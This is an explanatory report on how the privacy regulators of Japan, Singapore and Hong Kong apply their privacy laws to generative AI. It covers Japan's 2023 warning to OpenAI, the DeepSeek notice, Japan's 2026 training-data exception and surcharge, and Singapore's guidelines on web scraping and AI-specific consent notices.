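# Privacy regulators of Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong on generative AI

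## Who the three regulators are and what powers they have

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC, 個人情報保護委員会), Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) and Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) enforce their jurisdictions' general privacy laws. Since 2023 all three have applied those laws to generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images at a user's request.

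The three regulators enforce privacy laws that predate generative AI. Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) dates from 2003 and Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) from 2012, while Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance (PDPO) has been in force since 1996. Lawmakers have amended all three, but the regulators still work mostly with general rules on how organisations collect, use and pass on personal data (information about an identifiable person).

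### Where generative AI meets a privacy law

Personal data appears in generative AI's training data, prompts and outputs. Developers train chatbots on enormous amounts of text, much of it scraped (copied by automated programs) from the open web. The text includes people's names, addresses and illnesses, usually without their knowledge. Users then type in more personal data, about themselves and others. The company that runs the model, often in another country, receives these prompts and may keep them or use them for further training. The chatbot's answers may repeat facts about real people from the training text or make false claims about them. The PDPC's *Advisory Guidelines on use of Personal Data in AI Recommendation and Decision* (2024) also mention model inversion attacks, in which an attacker extracts information about the training data from a finished system.

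The following example raises different questions in Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong. Suppose a man's relative posts about his illness on an open web forum and gives his name. A developer scrapes the page, along with millions of others, and trains a chatbot on it. A travel agency later pastes a customer's letter into that chatbot. The man did not write the post and has never dealt with the developer. The customer chose to write to the agency, but about a trip. The agency is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, usually one built by another company, in its own work.

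### Who runs the regulators, and how independent they are

The Japanese commission's chair and eight members make decisions together. The commission belongs to the Cabinet Office as a separate organ. 個人情報保護委員会's *令和７年度年次報告*, the commission's annual report for the year to March 2026, explains that it is separate because it supervises both government bodies and companies and has to be independent of all of them. The prime minister appoints the chair and members for five-year terms, with the consent of both Houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament. The APPI expressly guarantees their independence in using their powers and protects their tenure. They must include people who know consumer protection, information technology and private business, as well as a nominee of the local governments' federations.

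Satoru Tezuka, previously a professor at Keio University, has chaired the commission since 23 May 2025 and is its first chair with an engineering background (Sakamaki, 2025, *Japanese parliament approves Satoru Tezuka as new data protection chief*). The commission oversees all of Japanese business and government. It had 237 staff posts in March 2026 and a budget of about ¥4.1 billion for the year.

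Singapore's PDPA designates the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) as the commission, so in law the two are the same body. IMDA is a statutory board, a public agency with its own legal personality, and it also has an economic mission. Informa Connect's *Ng Cher Pong*, a conference profile of its chief executive, lists job creation and investment in AI research among IMDA's tasks, alongside regulation. The commission sits in an IMDA group that also handles AI and data innovation, according to IMDA's *Data Innovation & Protection*.

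IMDA's chief executive used to be the PDPC's commissioner too. Tan Kiat How held both posts until 2020, as the PDPC's *New Commissioner for Personal Data Protection Commission* (2020) records, and Ng, chief executive since November 2025, also began with both. The posts were separated on 1 April 2026, when Denise Wong, deputy commissioner since July 2023, became commissioner. According to the PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026), she is in charge of all the commission's regulatory and enforcement decisions. She was still commissioner in August 2026, when DPEX Network's *PDPC Commissioner Denise Wong on Governing Agentic AI* (2026) appeared.

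The change weakened the link but did not end it. Wong remains an assistant chief executive of IMDA and oversees Singapore's policy on data and AI as well as the enforcement of its privacy law. The difficulty is that one official both helps the data economy grow and decides which of its companies have broken the law. The state investigating itself is hardly a concern, because the PDPA does not cover public agencies. Combining these roles probably leads to practical guidance, but it also gives outsiders less reason to assume that enforcement comes first.

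In Hong Kong the powers rest with the privacy commissioner, whom the PDPO makes a corporation sole, a legal person consisting of a single office-holder. The Chief Executive appoints the commissioner without a vote by the legislature, but needs its approval to remove one. Ada Chung Lai-ling has been commissioner since September 2020. The Hong Kong Government's *Ms Ada Chung Lai-ling reappointed as Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data* (2025) announced a second five-year term from 4 September 2025, and she was in office at the end of November 2026. She also chairs an advisory committee. The Hong Kong Government's *New members of Personal Data (Privacy) Advisory Committee appointed* (2025) shows that a government bureau announces the committee's membership and has a seat on it.

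### What the laws require

Under the APPI, a business that collects ordinary personal data does not generally need consent. It must specify its purpose and make that purpose known. Consent comes in for certain acts, which the law firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto sets out in Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026):

- using the data for a purpose that goes beyond what is reasonably related to the original one (Articles 17 and 18);
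- acquiring sensitive data, which includes a person's race, creed, medical history and criminal record;
- passing personal data to another organisation (Article 27), or to one in a foreign country without sufficient safeguards (Article 28).

Each of these has exceptions, for instance where a law requires the act or someone's life is at stake. Article 27 does not treat a supplier that handles data only on a business's behalf as another organisation, although the business must supervise it. Whether the travel agency needs its customer's consent therefore depends largely on what the chatbot company does with the letter. The APPI also applies to businesses abroad, including foreign AI companies, when they handle data about people in Japan in connection with offering them goods or services (Article 171).

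The man's illness is sensitive data, and the law may still restrict its use even though the post is public. In an unrelated case, a website gathered press reports about people named as sex offenders and published the details on a map. *個人情報保護委員会「令和７年度年次報告」のご報告*, by the lawyers 渡邉 and 越田 (2026), reports that the commission found the site had broken the ban on improper use and the limits on passing data to others, even though the material came from news reports.

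Singapore's PDPA, by contrast, makes consent the general condition for collecting, using or disclosing any personal data, sensitive or not, and then lists exceptions. One lets organisations collect and use publicly available personal data without consent. Others cover business improvement, meaning work on an organisation's own products and services, and research with a clear public benefit. With or without consent, the purpose must be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. In practice, a Singapore case often depends on how broadly an exception applies. A company that processes data on a client's behalf, which the PDPA calls a data intermediary, has fewer duties, chiefly to protect the data and not to keep it too long.

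The PDPO works through six data protection principles. They bind any "data user", meaning a person or organisation that controls the collection, holding, processing or use of personal data. An article on AI and Hong Kong privacy law from Chambers summarises them:

1. Collection must be lawful and fair, for a purpose directly related to the data user's activity, and not excessive.
2. The data user must take all practicable steps to keep the data accurate, and must not keep it longer than necessary.
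3. The data may serve only the purpose of its collection, unless the person gives express and voluntary consent to another.
4. The data user must take reasonable steps to keep the data secure.
5. The data user must be open about its policies and about the kinds of data it holds.
6. People have a right to see their data and to correct it.

Consent appears only in the third principle. A recent case of Chung's, unrelated to AI, shows how that principle works. Three domestic helpers gave lenders their employers' names, addresses and telephone numbers when applying for loans. The employers had shared these details for the job, and Chung found that using them in loan applications was a new purpose that required consent, according to the PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases Involving Misuse* (2026). The customer's letter raises a similar question about whether drafting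 a reply with a chatbot is still part of arranging the trip.

### What happens to those who break the rules

Japan's commission begins with administrative guidance, which is a formal request or advice that does not bind the recipient and is not a finding of a breach. It can then issue a recommendation, which is also not binding, but a business that fails to follow it may face an order (PPC, 2025). During this process, the commission can demand reports and inspect premises. Disobeying an order is a crime. Under the APPI, the maximum penalty is one year in prison or a fine of ¥1 million for an individual, and a fine of ¥100 million for a company.

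Nearly all of the commission's actions are guidance or advice, the lowest step. In the year to March 2026 it gave guidance or advice in 455 cases, made two recommendations and issued one order, according to figures that 渡邉 and 越田 take from its annual report. It had issued no orders the year before. Publicity partly serves the purpose that penalties might otherwise serve. The APPI provides for naming a business only when it defies an order, but the commission also publishes names in some guidance cases, for example when a service is widely used and people's rights are likely to be harmed.

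The single order was an emergency order, which needs no earlier recommendation. The commission issued it on 16 May 2025 to Business Planning, a Tokyo data broker that had sold mailing lists knowing that the buyer might use them illegally. Sakamaki (2025), in *Japanese data broker receives PPC emergency order for selling data*, called it the commission's first. Criminal proceedings are also rare. In January 2023 the commission reported a website operator to investigators for defying an order over personal data about large numbers of bankrupt people (個人情報保護委員会, *破産者等の個人情報を違法に取り扱っている事業者に対する個人情報の保護に関する法律に基づく対応について*, 2023).

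Katsuya Uga, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo and a leading scholar of administrative law, blames the law's wording for how few orders Japan's commission has issued. In a May 2026 interview with BUSINESS LAWYERS, *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正*, he said that Japan had issued one emergency order in the 20 years since the system began. Ordinary orders were also rare, because the commission had to show both that a business had ignored a recommendation without good reason and that serious harm to someone's rights was imminent. A business that stops the violation as soon as it receives an order escapes punishment, and police and prosecutors have little time for such offences.

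The count covers 20 years, but the commission took charge of the APPI only in January 2016, and some of the businesses that received guidance presumably complied. Still, a company faces little legal risk if it ignores the commission's first or second letter. The law that the Diet passed in July 2026 lowers the thresholds for orders and adds a limited surcharge.

Singapore's commission can act more directly. Under the PDPA, it can order an organisation to stop collecting, using or disclosing data in breach of the Act, or to destroy unlawfully collected data. It can also impose a financial penalty for an intentional or negligent breach without first issuing a warning. The maximum is S$1 million or, for an organisation whose annual turnover in Singapore exceeds S$10 million, 10 per cent of that turnover. For a large technology company, this is a far heavier penalty than any under current Japanese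 or Hong Kong law. The commission can impose financial penalties only for breaches of the Act, not for failure to follow its AI guidelines, which are not binding.

In Hong Kong, breaching a data protection principle is not an offence, but disobeying an enforcement notice is. Chung may close a case with a warning letter, as she did with the three domestic helpers, or serve a notice that directs the data user to remedy the breach. A first conviction for disobeying a notice carries up to two years in prison and a fine of up to HK$50,000 (roughly US$6,400). *AI網絡攻擊激增 私隱條例罰則過時* (李, 2026) reports that the maximum fine has not changed since 1996. The developer and the travel agency would therefore risk no fine in Hong Kong for even a serious breach of a principle if they obeyed the notice that followed.

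The PDPO is much harsher on doxxing, the disclosure of someone's personal data without consent in order to harm them. The maximum penalty is a fine of HK$1 million and five years in prison. Since a 2021 amendment, the commissioner's office has investigated and prosecuted these cases itself. Doxxing complaints fell from several thousand in 2021 to 144 in the first half of 2026, according to 香港中通社's *香港私隱公署上半年接2990宗投訴升逾六成* (2026), and Chung credits the law for the drop.

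Hong Kong has not yet amended the PDPO to give the commissioner a general power to fine. The authorities put an earlier reform plan on hold in 2024. Chung later said her office would consult lawmakers on compulsory breach reporting and related penalties (Kong, *Hong Kong plans to revive privacy law requiring firms to report data*). In October and November 2026, a wave of hacking hit companies and public bodies in the city. By 29 November 2026, the commissioner's office had received 339 data breach reports that year, up from 225 in the same period of 2025 (财新网, *香港黑客入侵个案猛增 港府拟引入资料外泄罚款机制*, 2026).

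The next day Chung proposed administrative fines, a review of criminal fines, mandatory breach reports and direct regulation of companies that process data for others, which the PDPO currently regulates only through their clients (李, 2026, *香港连续发生数十起黑客攻击致用户资料外泄事件，特区政府拟设强制通报及罚款机制*). The government has said that it will legislate on at least some of these proposals, including the rules for data processors (香港政府新聞網, 2026, *18項強化網絡安全措施陸續推出*). On 5 December lawmakers were still discussing the details. One of them, Johnny Ng Kit-chong, wanted a 72-hour deadline for breach reports and tiered penalties (陳, 2026, *吳傑莊倡強制通報資料外洩限72小時*).

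## Japan: the warning to OpenAI, the DeepSeek notice and the 2026 law

On 1 June 2023 Japan's commission sent a warning to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. It was the commission's first administrative guidance to a generative AI company, as indicated by the title of a newsletter by Ochiai and Hirayama (2023), *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform*. The commission acted under Article 147 of the APPI, which lets it give guidance and advice. The next day it published a summary of the warning and advice for users of generative AI services in *生成AIサービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023).

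### The warning to OpenAI

The commission told OpenAI not to acquire sensitive data without the person's prior consent, unless one of the APPI's exceptions applied. This covered everyone, whether or not they used ChatGPT. For material that OpenAI collected to train its models, the commission asked for four steps:

1. Take measures to keep sensitive data out of the material.
2. Reduce whatever sensitive data the material may still contain as soon as possible after collection.
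3. If sensitive data turns up even then, delete it or make the person unidentifiable as soon as possible, and before turning the material into a training dataset.
4. Stop collecting sensitive data from a particular site or third party if the person concerned or a body such as the commission asks, unless there is a good reason to refuse.

The third step probably matters most in practice. A developer that copies millions of web pages cannot check each one beforehand, so the commission accepted that some sensitive data would be collected and asked OpenAI to remove it before training. Removing it afterwards is much harder, and privacy experts quoted in *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny* (Sakamaki, 2023) wondered whether OpenAI could find and delete one person's data at all once ChatGPT had been trained on it.

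The commission also asked OpenAI not to handle sensitive data that users had typed into ChatGPT after opting out of training, unless it had a good reason. It further asked OpenAI to tell both users and non-users in Japanese, directly or by publication, why it used personal data about them.

The warning did not bind OpenAI. The Japan Times (2023) described it as administrative guidance and reported that the commission had not confirmed any specific violation. The commission said only that it might take further action if new concerns arose. Sakamaki's article, published a week later, mentions no reply from OpenAI. The commission's summary sets no deadline and does not ask OpenAI to report back, so outsiders have little evidence of whether the company took the four steps.

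Japanese lawyers disagreed about the warning. Sakamaki reported that Daisuke Tatsuno of Baker McKenzie told a seminar he was surprised the commission had acted so early and took it as a sign of stricter regulation. Ryoji Mori, a privacy lawyer, could not see why the warning dealt only with training and left out prompts and answers. His criticism is fair about answers, but the commission did make one request about opted-out prompts.

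Another privacy lawyer, Yoichiro Itakura, noticed that the commission distinguished between collecting data and acquiring it. OpenAI could collect pages containing sensitive data but could not "acquire" that data without consent. Itakura thought this was lenient by the commission's own standards. He also pointed out that the problem predated AI, since the commission had never made clear when someone may search the web for a politician's illness without the politician's consent.

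### Advice to users and the G7 statement

Alongside the warning, the commission advised businesses such as the travel agency to check, before entering personal data in a prompt, that this is necessary for the purpose they have specified. A business may be breaking the law if it enters the data without consent and the provider uses it for anything other than producing the answer. The commission therefore advised businesses to check that the provider does not train on such data. It gave public bodies similar advice and warned ordinary users that a chatbot might later repeat what they typed, correctly or incorrectly.

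Whether the travel agency acts lawfully therefore depends on the chatbot provider's terms. If the provider uses the customer's letter only to draft the reply, the agency has a good case that it is still arranging the trip. If the provider keeps the letter for training, the agency may have passed it on unlawfully.

Later in June 2023 the commission's chair presided over a meeting of the G7 countries' privacy authorities. Their joint statement on generative AI contained a much longer list of demands than the warning the commission had sent to OpenAI about three weeks earlier. The authorities noted that existing laws apply to generative AI, and they listed concerns about children's data, attacks that extract training data, and inaccurate or discriminatory answers. They wanted people to be able to see, correct and delete data about themselves, and developers to document their privacy assessments.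 They also noted that Italy's regulator had temporarily stopped a generative AI service and let it resume after improvements.

### The DeepSeek notice

When DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a popular chatbot in January 2025, the commission only published information for users, on 3 February. Hiroshima University's *Notice Concerning Generated AI such as DeepSeek, etc* reproduces it in English. DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English, so the commission explained in Japanese that, under the policy, DeepSeek stored users' data, including personal data, on servers in China and Chinese law applied to it. According to MLex's *Japan users warned of DeepSeek's data practices by Japanese privacy regulator* (2025), the laws that applied included China's intelligence law as well as its data protection and cybersecurity laws.

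The notice left users to decide whether to use DeepSeek. It contained no order to the company, no finding of a breach and no ban on using the service. Three days later, the secretariat of a government council on digital policy sent a separate notice about using DeepSeek and other generative AI at work.

DeepSeek revised its privacy policy on 14 February and removed users' typing patterns from the list of data it collected, but it still stored data in China (Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged*). South Korea's regulator went much further than Japan's. Downloads of the app stopped in South Korea during its inquiry, and in April 2025 it found that DeepSeek had breached privacy rules (Lee and Yim, Reuters, 2025). DeepSeek cooperated and the service resumed within ten weeks, which *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj,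 2026) attributes partly to the regulator's record of tough enforcement.

### What the 2026 law allows AI developers to do

The warning to OpenAI was based on the rule that a business needs consent to acquire sensitive data. In 2026 the Diet made an exception to that rule for AI development. The cabinet approved the bill on 7 April, the upper house passed it on 10 July, and the government promulgated it on 17 July as Act No. 56. The main provisions will take effect on a date the government has yet to choose. *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, by the lawyer 渡邉 (2026), gives 16 July 2028 as the latest possible date. Some criminal penalties start earlier, on 17 January 2027.

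The new Article 30-2 contains the exception for "statistical creation", which means analysing a large body of information to produce information about its general tendencies or characteristics. The result must not be information about an individual, and the activity must be one that the commission's rules list as posing little risk to people's rights. The government has confirmed that statistical creation can include AI development.

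In 渡邉's reading, the exception can cover pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from very large amounts of data, but it does not cover a system that scores job applicants or infers a named person's creditworthiness. Fine-tuning a model on particular people's preferences, or entering their records in prompts to get answers about them, may also fall outside it.

The exception removes the need for consent in two situations. The first is when a developer acquires sensitive data that is already public, for example by scraping. The second is when one organisation gives personal data to another to create statistics, and this data does not have to be public. A hospital could give a company patients' medical histories without asking the patients, and the government acknowledged in the Diet that the histories could include names.

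Several duties take the place of consent:

- **Publication.** A developer that scrapes sensitive data must first publish its name and what it is developing, and keep that information up to date for as long as it handles the data. When one organisation supplies data to another, both must publish such details.
- **Written agreement.** The supplier and the recipient must record that they are relying on the exception.
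- **No other use.** The developer or recipient may use the data only for the statistical creation it has announced. It could not, for instance, take sales leads from the data.
- **No onward provision.** A recipient generally cannot pass the data to anyone else. A developer that scraped the data itself can supply it once under the exception, but the chain ends there.

The supplier may also hand over only what the recipient needs. In a paper of 1 October 2026 on the rules it has to write, the commission's secretariat explains that a supplier must leave out high-risk data that the recipient does not need, unless removing it is technically difficult. Names are much harder to remove from thousands of doctors' notes than from a table of patients with a name column, and language models learn from free text like those notes. The safeguard is therefore likely to be weakest where generative AI developers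 would use the exception most.

### Models that can repeat personal data

It is unclear whether a developer can rely on the exception if its finished model can repeat personal data from the training text. The secretariat's October paper limits the exception to AI models and statistics from which any correspondence to particular individuals has been removed. Developers must also secure the original data, prevent anyone from restoring it and delete it when they no longer need it.

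On a strict reading, a chatbot that reveals a man's illness when someone enters his name would not qualify. But the paper does not explain how a developer should test for this. A model might reveal the illness only once in a million attempts, or only to a skilled attacker. The commission has yet to settle this in its rules and guidelines.

渡邉's *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* (2026), an account of the Diet debate, records an expert witness's objection that training a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model behind a chatbot, does not anonymise the data. An attacker may be able to recover training data from the finished model, or work out whether a particular person's data was used to train it. The government replied that the risk was extremely low because the exception requires developers to generalise data even further than existing anonymisation rules do. This reply describes what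 the law requires but does not address whether a trained model can still reveal personal data.

Both houses attached non-binding resolutions asking the government to make sure nobody can identify individuals by combining a model's output with other information. The lower house also warned against interpreting statistical creation too narrowly. The upper house dropped that warning, asked for a "proper" interpretation, and told the government to consider the risk that models identify people or infer sensitive data about them. A strict test would fit the upper house's resolution better, but it could exclude many of the models the government wants companies in Japan to build.

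渡邉 sees continuity with the 2023 warning because he expects the commission's rules to require developers to remove or disguise sensitive data before training. He may be right about the rules, but in 2023 the commission asked OpenAI to keep sensitive data out of what it collected, whereas the new law allows developers to collect such data from public sources if they follow the conditions.

### Surcharges and orders

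The same law gives the commission its first power to take money from a business that breaks the rules. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) lists five conditions for this surcharge, all of which must be met:

1. The business has committed one of the listed breaches. These include acquiring data by improper means, passing it on without the required consent and breaking the rules of the statistical creation exception.
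2. It received money or something else of value for the breach, or for ending it.
3. It did not take reasonable care to prevent the breach.
4. The harm to people's rights and interests is significant.
5. The breach affects more than 1,000 people.

The surcharge corresponds to what the business received, not to its turnover. It is higher for repeat offenders and lower for businesses that report themselves. A supplier of data must check a recipient's promise to use it for AI development, and the government told the Diet that a supplier who failed to do so might have to pay the surcharge.

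The surcharge conditions fit data brokers, who sell lists of names for a known price, much better than AI developers. A chatbot company charges for its service, and it is unclear how much of a subscription counts as payment for one unlawful set of training data. The list of breaches includes acquiring personal data by deception but not acquiring sensitive data without consent, an omission that opposition members criticised. A developer that relies on the exception and then misuses the data therefore risks a surcharge, while one that ignores the exception and openly scrapes sensitive data may not, at least for the scraping.

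According to 渡邉's account of the debate, the government admitted that it would also struggle to enforce payment against a foreign company with no assets in Japan.

The changes to orders could affect AI companies more. For an ordinary order, the commission will no longer have to show that serious harm is imminent, only that it may occur. Imminent harm becomes the threshold for emergency orders. The commission will also be able to order a business to inform the people affected, and to ask cloud and search companies to help stop a breach.

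### The debate over the law

The government wants to make Japan more competitive in AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026). It justifies dropping the consent requirement by arguing that statistics and general models reveal nothing about particular people, so making them does little harm. The government also resisted a general duty to remove names before supplying data, because that would burden hospitals and others that hold large amounts of free text.

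Medical records caused the most controversy. Members of the Centrist Reform Alliance, an opposition party in the lower house, objected that companies could receive named patient records without consent. Japan's special law on medical data allows only certified organisations to handle such data for research and development. The members argued that the new exception would make the general law laxer than the special one, because a company without certification could receive the data for AI development. The government answered that the two laws had different purposes and that certification would keep companies out. The health ministry added that the exception does not automatically release doctors from their duty of confidentiality.

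In the upper house, the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and a smaller group proposed to exclude sensitive data from the exception, but lost the vote. The Constitutional Democrats and Komeito then voted against the bill, as did Sanseito and the Communist Party. Mikishi Daimon argued for the Communists that the bill undermined the principle of consent and did nothing to limit profiling, the use of AI to infer what someone is like. The party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗, also reported that business groups had succeeded in narrowing the surcharge (*個人情報保護法改定案が可決*, 2026). The newspaper is partisan, but Sakamaki (2026), in *Japan data protection overhaul may test PPC's authority to regulate*, also described heavy industry lobbying and compromises during the drafting.

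Katsuya Uga, the administrative law scholar who blamed the old law for the lack of orders, supported some parts of the bill and criticised others. In his interview with BUSINESS LAWYERS, before the bill passed, he welcomed the lower thresholds for orders. He also saw a real need for the AI exception. In his view, developers can hardly avoid sensitive data when they scrape the web and cannot realistically ask every person for consent, so the most conscientious companies were the ones holding back.

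Uga's main criticism was that the surcharge does not cover security failures, so a company that saves money on security and then loses its customers' data will not have to pay it. The government said that such failures vary too much in seriousness and that the savings would be hard to calculate. It called the surcharge a "small start" and promised to review it after three years.

Uga also regretted that the government had dropped a plan to let consumer organisations sue on behalf of the people affected. Businesses had feared many lawsuits, but he noted that consumer organisations bring only about five injunction cases a year under a similar system. He argued that the commission has too few staff to enforce the law without such help. His point is especially relevant to the AI exception, which will rely on the commission to check whether developers' practices match what they publish.

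### The forum post and the letter, before and after

Until the main provisions take effect, the developer that scrapes the forum still needs the man's consent to acquire the data about his illness unless an existing exception applies, and none clearly covers a post by a relative. If the commission takes the same position as in 2023, it will expect the developer to remove the illness or the man's identity from the data before training. If the developer does not, the commission will probably respond first with another letter of guidance.

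Under the new law the developer can probably acquire the post without consent, because the test is whether the data was public at the time. It does not seem to matter that a relative made it public. The developer must publish what it is doing and use the post only for qualifying development. The man can ask it to stop using the data, but he would first have to discover that his illness was in the training set, and he is unlikely to learn that from a general notice on a company's website. If the finished chatbot outputs his name and illness together, the developer may never have qualified for the exception.

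Drafting a reply to the customer's letter is not statistical creation, so the agency must still follow the 2023 advice. The new law also directly prohibits a chatbot provider that handles the letter on the agency's behalf from using it beyond that task, for example to train a general model. However, the agency could decide to supply its customers' letters for training under the exception. It would need a written agreement with the provider, and both companies would have to publish what they were doing, but neither would need the customers' consent.

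## Singapore: when personal data may be used to build and run AI

Singapore's commission has issued two sets of guidelines on AI and personal data. The first, dated 1 March 2024, covers systems that make recommendations to people or decisions about them, such as film suggestions and credit scores. The second, dated 20 July 2026, covers generative AI. In both, the commission explains how it thinks the PDPA already applies.

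### Training without consent under the 2024 guidelines

A company that wants to train an AI system on its customers' data can ask for their consent. The PDPC also describes two exceptions that make consent unnecessary.

Under the business improvement exception, a company can use data it has lawfully collected to improve its products and operations, develop new ones, learn about customers' preferences or personalise what it offers. The exception applies only if the company could not reasonably achieve its purpose without data that identifies individuals, and if a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate. The commission's examples include a social network's recommendation engine and a tool that matches job candidates to vacancies. Companies can also use the exception to test a system, check it for bias or share data with other companies in their group.

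The commission lets companies take cost and industry practice into account, which makes the first condition less strict than it sounds. If personal data is a small part of a large dataset and would take disproportionate effort to anonymise, a company has a reason to use it as it is.

The research exception is for broader work with no product planned, and unrelated companies can use it to share data for joint research. It has four conditions:

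1. The research needs data that identifies individuals.
2. Using the data has a clear public benefit, as in precision medicine.
3. Nobody uses the results to make a decision affecting the individual.
4. Any published results do not identify the individual.

A company that discloses data to another for research must also consider whether asking people for consent would be impracticable.

### What companies must tell people about AI decisions

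Once a system is running, a company generally needs consent to use personal data for recommendations or decisions, and must tell people the purpose. One exception to the consent requirement is for legitimate interests, such as detecting crime. A company relying on this exception must make sure those interests outweigh any adverse effect on people, and tell them it is relying on the exception. It generally does not have to tell them when it relies on the business improvement or research exception.

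The commission encourages companies to explain which function needs the data, what kinds of data it uses, why those data are relevant and which details influence the result most. In one example, a video streaming service shows a pop-up saying that it analyses users' interests, browsing and viewing to recommend videos. Users can accept or decline. A link leads to more detail, including that the topics of videos they watch to the end are most likely to influence future recommendations.

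In another example, a bank that uses AI to help assess credit card applications writes a policy document about this use and gives it to applicants who request it. The bank is expected to do less than the company in the previous example, although its decisions matter more. However, the commission recommends more detail where the potential harm is greater, and suggests publishing such policies online. In a 2021 case, it found that HSBC had met its duties by providing information on how it used personal data and AI in credit assessments.

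A supplier that builds a bespoke AI system using its client's data is a data intermediary, a role with lighter duties, and must report data breaches to the client. The commission advises suppliers to record where training data came from and how they changed it. The client remains primarily responsible for choosing a system that can comply with the PDPA.

### The consultation on generative AI

The 2024 guidelines did not discuss generative AI (Data Protection Report, *Singapore releases new guidelines on the use of personal data in AI*, 2024). During the consultation, the insurer AIG (2023) had asked the commission to confirm that the guidelines were not meant for generative AI. In 2024 Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, said the commission was considering separate guidance on training generative AI (US-ASEAN Business Council, *Singapore Releases New Personal Data Guidelines for AI Systems*).

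The commission published a draft on 2 June 2026 and accepted comments until 1 July. Forty organisations commented, including Google, Meta, DBS and HSBC, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore spells out how personal data can be used in GenAI* (2026). The commission published the final guidelines on 20 July, with a closing note responding to the comments.

### Scraping the web and the test for digital barriers

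Under the publicly available exception, developers can scrape personal data that anyone can reach online without restrictions and train a model on it without consent. The exception covers health data too, so the developer in the running example can collect the relative's post about the man's illness from the open forum without asking him, as long as a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate. That test is vague, and ASIFMA, a trade association for banks and asset managers, asked the commission for benchmarks in its *Response to Public Consultation* (2026).

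Much online data is behind a digital barrier, such as a paywall, a login or a tool that blocks automated programs. Accounts differ on whether the exception for publicly available data can still cover it. White (2026), in *Singapore launches AI training data guidelines, expands PETs resources*, reported that there must be no barriers, and DPEX Network's *A Recap of Singapore's First Data Festival* (2026) also described paywalled data as outside the exception. But Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026) explains that a barrier does not by itself rule out the exception.

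The law firm's reading is almost certainly right. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026) notes that the commission gives examples of data that is publicly available despite a barrier. It also lists factors for developers to consider, which would be pointless if every barrier settled the matter:

- the purpose of the barrier, for instance to make money from the content;
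- its effect, especially whether the public at large can still get in or only a particular group;
- the number and complexity of the steps needed to reach the data;
- whether the same data is available elsewhere without restrictions.

The June draft gave three examples of data that passed this test, according to Drew Network Asia's *Singapore* (2026): public registers that charge a fee, news sites that offer a few free articles before charging, and large forums that anyone can join by registering. So the man's illness would probably count as publicly available even if the forum required a login. The developer would find it much harder to argue this about a small patients' group that vets its members.

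If someone could reasonably argue that data behind a barrier is not public, a developer that uses the data must record its reasoning in writing and show the record to the commission on request.

The draft had instead recommended, as best practice, that a developer planning to scrape data from behind a barrier first notify the organisation that controlled it. That organisation could then allow access, refuse and strengthen its barriers, or take an unresolved dispute to the commission (DSCI's *Brief on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* (2026)).

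The software industry disliked this idea. BSA (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that website owners would in effect decide whether the exception applied, and that the process mixed privacy law with contracts and copyright. According to *Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), small developers worried about having to contact every source. ASIFMA wanted to let developers go ahead if a website owner did not reply within a reasonable time.

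In its closing note, the commission acknowledged the concern that organisations might restrict access after being notified. White reports that the commission addressed this by requiring developers who use the exception to explain their purpose and how they will reduce the risks. The law firms' summaries of the final guidelines describe the written assessment but no notification step. The commission therefore appears to have replaced notification with the assessment, which is easier for developers but leaves website owners without an early warning.

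The commission instead advises organisations and individuals who do not want their data scraped to put up suitable barriers. That advice does not help the man, who neither wrote the post nor runs the forum. It is also unclear whether robots.txt, a file website owners use to request that automated programs stay away from a site, counts as a barrier. ACT wanted the commission to clarify the file's status. The final list of barriers includes tools that "detect and prevent" such programs, and robots.txt may not qualify because it only states a request.

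The commission did adopt BSA's suggestion to add restrictions based on a user's location. Rajah & Tann's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026) shows them in the final list. A developer must also comply with a website's terms of use and with other laws, which the draft treated as separate from the PDPA.

### Training on customers' data

Companies also train models on data from their own users. If they rely on consent, they must state explicitly that the purpose includes developing AI, which the commission calls an AI-specific notification. A general phrase such as "new product development" is not enough for large-scale training or fine-tuning. Computer Weekly reported an example from Teo in which a customer service team wants to fine-tune a model on call recordings containing names, addresses and billing details.

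The commission's reason is that a model might reveal sensitive data, such as children's data or health and credit records, or allow someone to reconstruct it. The data may be difficult to remove after training. A company that trains only on anonymised data does not need to give the notice.

The commission encourages companies to state what the model does, what data they will use, how they will use it and how people can refuse or withdraw consent. Drew Network Asia's account of the draft described these points as a minimum. BSA called them too prescriptive and warned that people would tire of so many notices. ASIFMA thought a general statement that data would be used for "AI-related purposes" should usually be enough.

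The commission replied that it did not require a list or a standard format, provided that the notice allowed meaningful consent. A call centre can simply update its privacy policy or call script, according to Lee (2026), in *AI-specific notifications mandatory for firms using personal data to train AI models*. Companies could therefore choose the form of the notice, but it still had to mention AI development explicitly.

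A company also cannot refuse to serve people because they do not consent to AI training on their data, unless the training is reasonably necessary for the service. It needs fresh consent if training differs materially from the purpose for which it collected the data. This requirement is hard to reconcile with ASIFMA's request that companies not have to go back to existing customers.

The notices that Lee's headline calls mandatory are required only of companies that need consent. The business improvement exception still applies. A bank that fine-tunes its customer service chatbot on its own call records could argue that it is improving an existing service and cannot reasonably do so with anonymised recordings. If the commission agreed, the bank would need neither consent nor an AI-specific notification, and its customers might never learn about the training.

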